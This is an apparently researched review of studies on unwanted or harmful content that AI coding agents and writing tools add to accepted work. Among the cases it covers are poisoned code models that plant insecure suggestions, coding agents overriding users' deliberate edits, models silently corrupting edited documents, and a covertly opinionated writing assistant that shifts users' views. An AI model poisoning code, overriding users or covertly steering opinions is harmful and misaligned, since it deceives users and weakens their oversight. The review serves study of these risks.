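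The same data give a rough idea of how often this happens. The researchers found that 1,888 of the tested blocks changed behavior in a way that the developer's patch did not consistently share, or about 28 for every hundred patches. Nobody has established how many were harmful. No human reviewers judged whether the flagged blocks should be removed, and the study covers only patches that solved their task. The researchers work at Microsoft, which owns the company that makes the agent they tested, though a few models scored about the same when run through other agent software.

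### Removing the unneeded blocks

A developer does not have the benchmark's hidden tests, so Goel and colleagues tried three ways of shortening patches without them. The first was to stop the agent as soon as its own tests passed. The second was to show a model the finished patch, usually its own, and ask it to justify every hunk and drop any it couldn't. The third, pruning, was to remove each block in turn and leave it out if the available tests still passed.

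The researchers measured the second and third methods against the stricter check. Precision is the share of removed blocks that were unneeded, and recall is the share of unneeded blocks that the method removed.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Patches that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model audits the patch | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Pruning with the agent's tests | 39.6% | 66.5% | 86.6% |
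| Pruning with the agent's and the project's tests | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |

Stopping early raised the average code score only from 0.700 to 0.710, because most of the unneeded code was already there when the tests first passed.

Pruning found about two-thirds of the unneeded code, but more than half of the blocks it removed were needed, and it broke roughly one working fix in nine. Most of its mistakes were in code whose behavior neither set of tests exercised. It also requires tests that run on their own and pass reliably, and only 2,495 of 6,724 patches had them.

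The audit was safer but missed nearly two-thirds of the unneeded blocks. Still, the models could partly identify unrequested behavior. Among blocks the tests did not need, they dropped 40.5% of those whose behavior was absent from the developer's patch, but only 14.7% of those whose behavior was also in the patch.

Neither method is reliable enough to delete code without supervision. Reviewers could use either one to find the blocks most worth reading, although the study did not test this use.

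### How reviewers treat agents' pull requests

Code review is usually the last chance to remove an addition in a team project. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* compared 567 pull requests made with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in early 2025 with 567 that the same developers had made without it in the same projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the agent's pull requests and 91.0% of the others. Of the pull requests they merged, they left similar shares unchanged (54.9% of the agent's and 58.5% of the others).

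The agent's pull requests were larger than the human ones, with a median of 48 added lines against 24, and more of them served more than one purpose (39.9% against 12.2%). The most common combinations paired a feature, a fix or a refactoring with tests, so reviewers probably welcomed many of the extras. Reviewers explicitly cited size in only three of the 92 rejections, once asking for "smaller, more focused PRs", but they gave no reason in 59.

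*AI builds, We Analyze* (Ghammam and Almukhtar, 2026) examined 387 agent pull requests that changed build files, which control how a program is compiled and packaged. Developers merged 61.4% of them, in most cases right after the automated checks passed and without anyone editing the code. Reviewers often wrote only "LGTM", short for "looks good to me". An automated scan found 364 new quality problems in 66 of the 945 files, including 63 cases of missing error handling and five hardcoded credentials. The study does not link these problems to individual merge decisions, so it is unclear how many were merged. A short approval can follow a careful reading, particularly when the change only updates a version number.

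*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of merged agent pull requests in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen towards 14%, the usual level for pull requests written by humans. The drop may not mean that reviewers have become more careful, because the researchers also cite a study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. The two findings can both be true if more pull requests get a reviewer but each reviewer looks less closely.

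The figures also depend on who counts as a reviewer. In the same data, the developer who had invoked the agent was the only one to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests, while the comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Developers know what they asked the agent to do, so they can recognize an unrequested addition that a colleague would take for part of the task, but they may also have stopped looking once the fix worked.

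Reviewers describe themselves as much more cautious. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people with code-review experience and asked how likely they would be to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed its automated checks. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Type of change | Human-written | AI-written |
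|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behavior | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring said to preserve behavior | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Concurrency | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex feature logic | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Reviewers were more reluctant about AI-written changes in all eight categories, and the differences were statistically significant on the full rating scale even where the percentages are close. The largest gap was for refactoring, which is supposed to reorganize code without changing what it does. This suspicion is justified, because much of the unneeded code that Goel and colleagues found changed behavior while still passing the tests. Rahman and colleagues describe the gaps as upper bounds, because they always asked about AI changes second and worded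 the question in a way that drew attention to the lack of a human explanation.

About half of those surveyed (51.0%) said they postpone or skip very large, unsplit AI pull requests. One respondent, who now asks for smaller stages, wrote, "I no longer review broad generated refactors in one pass". This requires the contributor to split the changes, so the project can accept one part without the others.

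These answers are hard to reconcile with the quick approvals in the build-file study. Practices may have changed, since much of the evidence from pull requests dates from 2025. The survey also measures what people say they would do, and someone who intends to question every unexplained refactoring may still approve one quickly when the review queue is long.

### When the user edits the agent's code

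A developer who trims an agent's patch often keeps working with the agent, whose next edits may undo the trimming. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found that users had changed project files themselves in 59.0% of SWE-chat sessions, then tested how nine models respond to such changes on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

For each task, a separate agent wrote a small, plausible but deliberately wrong edit, averaging seven lines, to code that the task depended on. The researchers kept the edit only if the task's tests still failed after they applied the correct fix on top of it. When the model under test opened the relevant code, the software inserted the edit and sent a message presenting it as the user's work, up to three times per task.

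The models solved an average of 7.7 percentage points fewer tasks when a user made a conflicting edit. GPT 5.5 lost only 1.3 points, while Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. In 63.3% of the runs that succeeded without the edit but failed with it, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. In another 13.9%, the model had replaced it with other incorrect code. Small edits that helped with the task made almost no difference to the seven models tested on them (−0.1 points), so the interruption alone did not cause the failures.

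In many of the failed runs, the models left the user's code alone even when it stopped them from completing the task. The strongest models overrode it much more often. In a smaller sample of runs, GPT 5.5 acted against the user's last edit 90% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 80% of the time. This was the right choice in this benchmark because the edits were wrong by design.

When a user correctly deletes the invoice function's error handling, by contrast, the tests pass with or without it, so they give the agent no evidence of what the user wants. SWE-Touch contains no clear case like this. Its helpful edits come closest, but it reports only how many tasks the models solved, not whether those edits were still there at the end. A model that does better on this benchmark because it is willing to override users could therefore also restore code that a user removed on purpose. Liang and colleagues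 saw models do this in their small test with completions.

Telling the agent about an edit did not reliably help. Tan and colleagues tested four models with and without a user message announcing the edit, and three solved slightly fewer tasks with the message. An agent that cannot tell whether a deletion was deliberate could ask, but in SWE-chat, Claude Code stopped to ask the user a question in only about 3% of turns.

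## Security flaws in accepted code

Controlled experiments give people the same tasks with and without an AI assistant, so they allow a fairer comparison than SWE-chat's scans of real commits. They also show that most of the flaws are in the code the user asked for, so rejecting unrequested additions would not remove them. For example, a function can correctly add a student to a database but also let an attacker run database commands by entering them in the name field, a flaw called SQL injection. The line that adds the student is also the line with the flaw, so the user can't reject one and keep the other.

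### Accidental weaknesses

The best-known early experiment, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), suggested that assistants make people's code less secure. It gave 47 people, 85% of them students, five short programming tasks. Thirty-three participants had an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model, and 14 had no AI. The table gives the share of participants whose answer was fully secure.

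| Task | With assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from one folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number as text (C) | 21% | 14% |

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. After Perry and colleagues adjusted for participants' backgrounds and corrected for multiple tests, the assistant had no significant effect on any single task, and the pooled effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). On every task, participants with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than participants without it did.

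All of these flaws were in functions the participants had been asked to write. In the folder task, the instructions stated the security requirement. One participant asked the assistant to add it and got a check that tested only the start of the file path. The participant accepted the answer, although a path can start in the right folder and still lead outside it. The researchers used screen recordings to trace mistakes to the AI, the internet or the participant, but they did not measure whether participants had read the code they copied.

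Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found little or no harm from AI code completion. They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, gave half of them a completion tool modeled on Copilot, and then searched the code for flaws by hand. The assisted group had fewer severe flaws per line, but the statistics support only the weaker claim that its rate was at most 10% higher than the other group's.

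The result also depends on whether flaws are counted per function or in total. In functions that compiled, the assisted students averaged 2.21 severe flaws per function and the others 2.09. Because the assisted group also finished more functions, it produced 451 severe flaws in total, compared with 290 for the other group. A project that accepted all the assisted group's code would get more working features but also more flaws.

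Sandoval and colleagues traced 36% of the assisted group's flaws to accepted suggestions and 63% to code the students had written themselves. Suggestions made up about 34% of the code, so they had flaws at roughly the same rate as the students' own work. Here too, the flaws were in the requested functions. The logs recorded what students accepted but not whether they had read it.

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. Perry's Python and JavaScript tasks mostly depended on choosing a safe library or method, and the assistant often chose an unsafe one. In C, people make plenty of memory errors without an assistant, and Perry's C task showed no clear harm either. The tools also differed, as Sandoval's students got short suggestions at the cursor, while Perry's participants requested code in a separate window and copied it over.

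Two studies published in 2026 used newer models and found no significant effect on security. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional developers complete one Java task with Copilot, running GPT-4o, and another without it. On the harder task, 20 of 22 developers produced working code with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it. No solution in either condition was fully secure, even though the researchers had said they would assess security. Three developers recognized that their Copilot-assisted solution was insecure, and eight recognized that their unaided solution was.

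This study found a rare case of a security flaw in a feature nobody had requested. The harder task was to obtain an access token, which lets a program into a user's account. The instructions said not to store the token, but some participants' programs did, always without encryption. This happened with and without Copilot, so Copilot was not necessarily the cause. One participant asked Copilot for a security review, received advice about storing credentials safely and left the code unchanged.

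For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), Jost, Horstmann and colleagues hired 159 developers to build login and link-management features for a website. They scored each working submission on five kinds of vulnerability, with 5 the most secure. The average was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version of Google's Gemini and 2.26 with the paid version, but the differences were not statistically significant. Gemini users stored passwords insecurely about half as often as developers without AI. In every group, at least 93% of submissions lacked protection against forged requests. All of these weaknesses were in features the developers had been asked to build. Gemini users estimated that they had adopted about 57% of its suggestions, but the researchers saw only the finished code, so they could not tell what anyone had read.

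Because none of these experiments measured reading, they cannot separate developers who never looked at a flaw from those who looked and missed it. They show roughly how much harm gets through, but not the values of two terms in the earlier formula: *r*, the share of additions examined, and *d*, the chance of spotting a harmful one. The two failures need different remedies. An interface that makes checking quicker could help developers who don't look, but it would do little for someone who reads the name of a weak encryption method and doesn't recognize the problem. The studies also provide almost no evidence about *q*, the chance that an unrequested addition is harmful, because they rarely classify flaws by whether the user wanted the code around them.

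### What current agents write by themselves

Most measurements of current models don't involve people. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) took 150 vulnerabilities from real software, removed the code around each one and asked agents to write it again. They made three tasks of different sizes from each vulnerability. The instructions described what the code should do but didn't mention security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

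The six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. A developer who tried out the features before accepting the code would usually have found that they worked, but would often have accepted insecure code.

The benchmark covers only places where a vulnerability had already occurred and favors difficult ones, so these figures don't describe ordinary programming. They also don't show that agents are worse than people. The researchers kept a task only if the original vulnerable code failed its security test, so the human code scores zero by design.

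Other benchmarks give different rates but show the same gap between working and secure code. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found exploitable vulnerabilities in more than 70% of the working code that agents wrote for its benchmark, SusVibes. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), frontier models' pass rates on SusVibes are still 38 to 44 percentage points higher for functional tests than for security tests. On BaxBench, which tests models on writing web backends, the leading closed models produce working, secure code 56% to 59% of the time, compared with 26% to 33% for a group of weaker open models. Better models write safer code, but their users still can't assume that a working program is secure.

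Once accepted, a flaw can also spread. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 C and C++ tasks twice, changing only the security of similar code elsewhere in the project. The agents' share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average when that code was insecure. The effect was much smaller for new web applications, where the share was 3.4 points lower with insecure applications beside them than with no neighboring applications. The copied flaws were in the requested code, which no human reviewed.

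When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time. Mousavi and colleagues added a request for a security review to saved Copilot chats. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases where the code allowed an outdated security protocol, but only 42% of cases where the code failed to check the server's name. A developer could therefore catch some flaws by asking for a review before accepting code. But Sun and colleagues asked only about code they knew to be vulnerable, so their figure doesn't show how many false alarms such reviews would raise.

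### Invented packages

A single line of a useful answer can also bring in code from outside the project. Developers download packages of published code from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Suppose the rewritten invoice function imports a package that retries failed saves, but the model has made up the package's plausible name. Installation fails if no such package exists, and the developer finds out. But if an attacker has registered the name, installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs on the developer's computer. The loop fix is still correct, so the developer has little reason to suspect the import.

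Spracklen and colleagues made the standard early measurement, using 16 models from 2023 and 2024 to generate 576,000 code samples. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that the commercial models in that study invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and the open models 21.7%. Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models, released between October 2025 and March 2026, and checked the package names against the live registries. These models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they named, and 2.2% to 3.4% of all their answers contained at least one invented package. The one open model among the five, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the commercial ones.

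The commercial rate has therefore barely moved since 2024. Churilov's figures may be slightly low, because the prompts have been public since January 2025 and the models may have trained on them. But the models answered without tools, and an agent can look up a package before naming it. Very small models remain much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Adding retrieved reference text to the prompt cut this to 11.5%.

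Few invented package names become malicious packages. Of the 2,282 names that Churilov collected, 25 were registered within about six months, at least one of them with malware. As a rough illustration, if 3% of answers contain an invented package and someone registers 1% of those names, about three answers in 10,000 would include a package that a stranger had published. Many of those packages would be harmless, since researchers and defenders register names too. But an attacker would choose names that models repeat, and all five models invented the same 104 names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

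When a model invents a package name, the name may be the only error because the requested feature needs a package, or the whole import may serve an addition the user didn't request, such as the retries in the invoice function. The studies count both cases together. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) instead distinguishes packages the model invents unprompted from those it uses because the prompt named something fictional.

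There is less evidence about what developers do next, and Churilov did not study them. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites the security researcher Lanyado, who found that developers installed invented packages once someone had registered them, but an installation doesn't show whether the developer had read the import line. Churilov's rates also don't include real packages at outdated versions with known flaws. Those install without an error, so a developer would have even less reason to notice them.

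### Planted insecure code

An attacker may also be able to corrupt the model by adding bad examples to its training data. This attack, called poisoning, makes the model suggest insecure code for certain kinds of request while it otherwise behaves normally. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether professional developers would notice the insecure code. The researchers divided 30 developers from three companies into groups of ten. One group had a poisoned completion tool, another had a poisoned tool that wrote code from a typed description, as a chatbot does, and the third had no AI tool. The researchers did not tell the developers that the tools were poisoned.

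The participants had to encrypt social security numbers, search a student database and look up internet addresses. The first task had two planted flaws and the others had one each. The last column shows how many developers without a tool made the same kind of mistake.

| Flaw | Kept planted code, chat-style tool | Kept planted code, completion tool | Made the mistake with no tool |
|---|---|---|---|
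| Fixed encryption key | 90% | 40% | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% | 30% | 11% |
| SQL injection | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| Operating-system command injection | 70% | 30% | 20% |

Across the four flaws, users of the chat-style tool kept the planted code in 33 of 40 cases and users of the completion tool in 13 of 40. For SQL injection, the chat-style tool mostly replaced a mistake developers would have made anyway. Its effect was clearest for the encryption mode, where only one of the nine developers who finished the task without a tool chose a weak mode. Users of the completion tool often wrote flaws of their own, and 80% of them ended up with an insecure key.

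The difference between the tools may reflect how often developers saw the planted code rather than how carefully they read it. Most developers with the completion tool first searched the web, then pasted or retyped what they found. Pasting didn't trigger the planted suggestions, and people who were retyping often ignored them. The other group started with the tool, so its members were more likely to see the planted code. The study reports the share of all developers who kept that code, not the share of those who saw it, so it can't separate the two explanations. It is also small, and its 2023 tools were much weaker than current ones.

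The planted flaws were all in code the developers had asked for. Of these user studies, this is the only one with much evidence about how developers read the code, because the researchers watched them work and interviewed them afterwards. Developers using the chat-style tool typically skimmed its code and checked its logic. Four of the ten were not confident that they understood the code, so they pasted it in and checked whether it did what the task required. A security specialist using the completion tool had already chosen a safe encryption mode, but while fixing an unrelated error, he accepted a suggestion that switched to the weak mode.

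Another participant, who was using the chat-style tool, recognized the problem and tried to replace the fixed encryption key with a random one, but ran into errors and accepted the fixed key when time ran short.

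## Drafted replies, edited documents and suggested sentences

When an AI tool drafts a reply or rewrites a paragraph, unwanted content stays in unless somebody notices it by reading. That person may be reading quickly because the tool was supposed to save time. Developers who accept code without reading it can still check it by running the program, but drafted text has no equivalent test.

### Replies a clinician has to check

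More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians deal with messages that patients send through online portals, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The tool drafts a reply, which the clinician can send, edit or ignore. A draft can combine a correct explanation and a kind opening with outdated advice.

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors check such drafts. In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area worked through 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft to review and edit. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One had a typo in a medication's name, and one gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccines. Another missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach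 bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians handled four AI-drafted replies that contained errors. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each of these drafts unchanged. Each error was missed by at least 13 of them, and on average they missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one physician corrected all four.

For each faulty draft, at most nine physicians sent it unedited and at least 13 left the error in, so at least four edited the text and still sent the error. Those physicians had read some of the draft closely enough to want changes. A log that counted edited drafts as reviewed would have included their replies, even though the error remained.

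These physicians caught about one-third of the errors, which is the value of r · d in the earlier formula. The study can't show whether they missed the rest because they skimmed (a low r) or because they read the text without noticing the problem (a low d). Both r and d may also vary by error. A misspelled drug name is visible on the page, while the ketoacidosis reply reads well on its own and is wrong only in light of the patient's message.

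The simulation tested only 20 physicians, and none answered the same messages without a draft, so some might have missed the ketoacidosis even when writing from scratch. The researchers also suggest that the physicians' attention slipped because most drafts were fine. If so, a more reliable tool could make people worse at catching its remaining errors. After the task, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the tool's performance, and 75% believed its drafts were safe to use.

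In real clinics, most drafts never reach a patient. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarizes 23 studies, including several pilots in working clinics. English and colleagues found that staff used 12% of drafts, Afshar and colleagues 17.5%, and Garcia and colleagues 20%. The figure rose to 35.8% in a follow-up to the Afshar pilot that added nurses. In the original Afshar pilot, clinicians used 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. If that is a share of all drafts, they sent about one in seven of the drafts they used nearly as written. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also describes low use of drafts in live pilots, and says nearly all drafts needed editing before they were sent.

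These findings fit Biro's. Clinicians can discard most drafts and still check the rest poorly, because deciding whether a draft is useful takes less work than verifying it. Low use reduces the number of errors that reach patients, but it doesn't show how carefully clinicians read the drafts they keep.

A rough calculation shows how much low use matters. In a study by Chen and colleagues that Hu's review covers, about 7% of drafts replying to hypothetical cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death. If clinicians use 20 of every 100 drafts, 7% of those are dangerous and clinicians miss two-thirds of the dangerous ones, then about one dangerous reply goes out per 100 drafts, compared with nearly five if they used every draft. These numbers come from different specialties and tools, and clinicians probably discard bad drafts more often than good ones, which would lower both results.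 But if the drafts improve and clinicians use more of them, low use will protect patients less.

When clinicians use a draft, they often keep only part of it. Tai-Seale and colleagues, also in Hu's review, examined more than 10,000 replies and gave examples of physicians who kept a draft's pleasantries but substantially edited the rest. This is how partial acceptance is meant to work. But physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply and sent longer messages.

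Other estimates of the time saved are small. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes research at NYU in which using a draft cut about 20 seconds from a clinician's response time, though reviewing and editing might offset that gain. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations also found that drafts could sometimes add editing work, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI drafts for patient portal replies*. Because the savings are so small, a clinician who checks every draft thoroughly may take longer than one who writes the reply unaided. That would help explain why clinicians ignore most drafts and skim the others.

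### Documents that degrade with each edit

A drafted reply is new text, so the clinician at least expects to read all of it. Someone who asks a model to reorganize a document has less reason to reread the parts that were supposed to stay the same.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how much of a document survives when a model edits it repeatedly and nobody checks the results. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, subtitles, music notation and Python code. Each test pairs a real document a few pages long with five to ten possible editing tasks. The model also receives related documents it doesn't need, as it might in an office.

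The researchers used tasks that can be undone, so they could score the results without writing a correct answer for every edit. In one task, the model splits an organization's accounts into separate files by type of expense. A new session, with no memory of the first, then merges the files back into one list in date order. A perfect model would return the original accounts. The researchers chained ten of these round trips, for 20 edits in all.

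They then compared the final document with the original using a program written for that kind of document. For recipes, the program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips and weights them 40%, 40% and 20%. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g does not lower the score, but changing 200 g to 800 g lowers it a lot. The table gives average scores out of 100 for four of the 19 models. Its last column gives the share of runs in which the score fell by at least ten points in a single round trip.

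| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a large failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The three best models lost about a quarter of the content on average. Python was the only field in which most models kept at least 98% of the document. In a separate analysis of single round trips, GPT 5.2 damaged documents written in ordinary prose more than repetitive or numerical ones.

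Individual documents mostly survived some edits almost perfectly and then lost a lot at once, although the averages look like slow, steady decay. These large failures accounted for at least 80% of the total damage for every model. The damage is therefore easy to miss when a user checks only some of the edits. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, a user who carefully checked the first round trip would have found no large failure in 93.5% of runs, and might reasonably have stopped checking. By the twentieth edit, more than a third of the runs had had one.

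When Laban and colleagues varied document length, GPT 5.4's final score fell from 91.4 for documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to 59.9 for those of about 10,000. Users are also least likely to reread long documents in full.

Four models did slightly worse when the researchers gave them tools for reading and writing files and running code, which could have let them change only the relevant lines. GPT 5.4's score, for example, fell from 71.5 to 68.3. The models often used the tools to write out whole files again, which exposes every line to error. The researchers' tool setup was basic, so a better one might help.

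The type of damage matters as well as the amount. Laban and colleagues separated missing content from altered content by counting elements such as ingredients or ledger entries before and after. If s is the similarity score on a scale from 0 to 1, then

coverage = elements returned / original elements, up to a maximum of 1

deletion = 1 − coverage

corruption = coverage − s

Suppose a model is given a recipe with ten ingredients and returns it with nine, for a score of 0.7. Coverage is 0.9, so deletion accounts for 0.1 of the 0.3 loss and corruption for the other 0.2. This split is approximate, because if the model drops one ingredient and invents another, it still returns ten, and the whole loss counts as corruption.

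Deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the damage from the weakest models, but only 22% to 27% of the damage from Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the rest was content that was still there but wrong. The researchers argue that readers may notice deletions more easily because the document gets shorter, whereas finding altered content takes careful review. They didn't test this on people, but it is plausible, since an entry of $4,100 that used to be $1,400 looks like any other entry. A diff would reveal the change if the rest of the document stayed the same, but a reorganization moves almost every line, so the diff marks nearly everything as changed.

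If the argument is right, better models make fewer errors, but the typical error is harder to spot. In the formula, n or q falls but so does d, so the number of errors users keep falls by less than the number the model makes.

A low score on the benchmark may mean that the model failed at the reorganization the user asked for, changed something it should have left alone, or both. Each score also covers two edits, so it can't show which one caused the errors. Few people would make 20 edits without ever looking at the document. The models date from March 2026 or earlier, and progress has been fast. GPT 5.4 came out 16 months after the version of GPT 4o in the table and scored almost five times as high.

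### AI reviewers and a single changed word

A user who can't compare two long documents by eye might ask another model to do it. Laban and colleagues tried this as a way to score their benchmark. When the original and returned documents were of similar length, GPT 5.4's ratings correlated at only 0.47 with the scores from the specialized programs. Model reviewers tended to rate damaged documents too highly because the documents still looked similar to the originals.

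In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) investigated one reason for such mistakes through an experiment run in November 2026. The experiment used 80 short passages, each with one planted change to the strength of a claim. One passage said a mineral sample held "roughly" 1.5 percent water, and the change made it "exactly" 1.5 percent. Other changes turned "may" into "will" or "some" into "all". The new wording is stronger than the original, and nothing in the passage supports the difference.

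Four AI models then judged whether the altered passage preserved the original meaning. They judged each change under three conditions:

- **Alone.** The rest of the passage was identical to the original.
- **Inside a rewrite.** Another model call had reworded every other sentence, but the sentence with the planted change stayed exactly the same.
- **With a checklist.** The rewrite was the same, but the instructions told the judge to check each claim for qualifications, negation, certainty, frequency, scope and causes.

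The correct answer was always to reject the passage. The table shows how often each model wrongly approved it. The totals vary because some calls produced no usable answer.

| Model | Alone | Inside a rewrite | With a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
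| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

All four models approved the same changed sentence more often when the surrounding text had also been rewritten. Among passages with a valid answer in both conditions, no model approved the change alone but rejected it inside the rewrite. The test isolates the effect of bundling because the harmful change is identical in both conditions and only the amount of acceptable change around it differs.

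The judges sometimes mentioned the change and approved the passage anyway. DeepSeek V4 Flash rejected a passage in which "we often mistake familiarity for understanding" had become "we always mistake". When the same change appeared inside a full rewrite, the model mentioned it, called it minor and approved the passage. With the checklist, it rejected that rewrite and cited the change in frequency. The model had already mentioned the change without the checklist, so for this passage the checklist changed the standard it applied.

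The checklist result is promising but incomplete, because a judge that rejected every rewrite would also score perfectly on the altered passages. Kaliutau included passages that the judges should have approved, but these differed from the original only by a heading, so they don't show how often the checklist would make a model reject a faithful rewrite. With the checklist, GLM 5.3 Flash accepted only 69 of the 77 passages with a new heading, which gives some reason for concern.

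The rewrites also contained other changes, and a reviewer found that 20 of a sample of 24 might have altered the meaning in some further way. These changes can't easily explain why approvals rose, since they gave the judges more reasons to reject. They could explain part of the checklist's benefit, because a judge might reject a passage for a different change and miss the planted one. At least one rewrite softened the planted change by adding an explicit exception to "always", which would make approval more defensible.

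The experiment tested only a few relatively small models and no people, so human readers might do better or worse. But readers who see only the approved rewrite can't consult the original. Kaliutau cites a 2014 study of a similar situation, in which Sumner and colleagues examined news about health research that had found only correlations. When a university's press release overstated the findings as cause and effect, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release did not. Some of the difference may come from the research itself being easier to exaggerate, but the result suggests that later readers seldom restore missing caveats.

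### Suggestions that lean one way

In the cases so far, users could have solved the problem by finding and removing the unwanted content. But suggestions that express an opinion may affect people in ways that deleting the text does not undo.

In the best-known experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The rest had a writing assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused for about a second and a half. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad. Participants pressed Tab to accept suggestions one word at a time, the smallest practical unit.

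Afterwards, 500 other people labeled the opinion in each sentence, so the labels didn't depend on the researchers' judgment. Participants with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely as the unassisted group to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Written opinions shifted by an average of half a standard deviation in each direction (d = 0.5).

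Participants then answered a survey about their own views. Of those who had written with the favorable assistant, 45% said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the unassisted group. The shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.22), and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (d = 0.19). The effect on attitudes was less than half as large as the effect on the text. Much of the slant in what people wrote apparently didn't carry over into the opinions they reported minutes later.

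Some participants may have accepted suggestions because they wanted to finish a paid task quickly. Those who took less than 160 seconds showed a larger shift in their writing. But the writing of people who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences also shifted (d = 0.34), so haste explains only part of the shift.

Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% said the assistant's suggestions were not reasonable and balanced when it agreed with them, rising to 30% when it disagreed. Even then, more than half called the suggestions balanced. This fits people's tendency to filter suggestions by whether they agree with them. They find nothing to reject in a biased selection of true statements, and they never see the opposing arguments it leaves out.

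In experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in 2026, Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that warnings about the assistant's bias did not prevent the shift in attitudes. Röttger and colleagues had similarly found that writers who were aware of the distortions still preferred the AI-assisted text.

#### What happens when people refuse the text

If attitudes shifted even among people who accepted almost no suggestions, then rejecting suggestions would not protect a writer from their influence. Jakesch and colleagues don't report attitudes separately for this group, although about one in four participants with an assistant accepted no suggestions. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves.

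The overall result doesn't settle the question either. If the quarter who accepted nothing were unaffected, the ten-point difference between the favorable-assistant group and the unassisted group would require a shift of about 13 points among the other three-quarters, which is possible. Directly comparing participants who accepted suggestions with those who accepted none would not be conclusive, because people who already disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions.

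There is better evidence that refused suggestions affect what people write about. *Reactive Writers* reanalyzed 1,291 writing sessions from Jakesch's experiment, using language models to sort the suggestions and essays into 20 topics, such as addiction or global connections. The odds that a topic appeared in an essay were about four times as high if the participant had seen at least one suggestion on it, and still 1.65 times as high when counting only the words participants had typed themselves. Each extra suggestion on a topic was associated with about two more self-written words on it.

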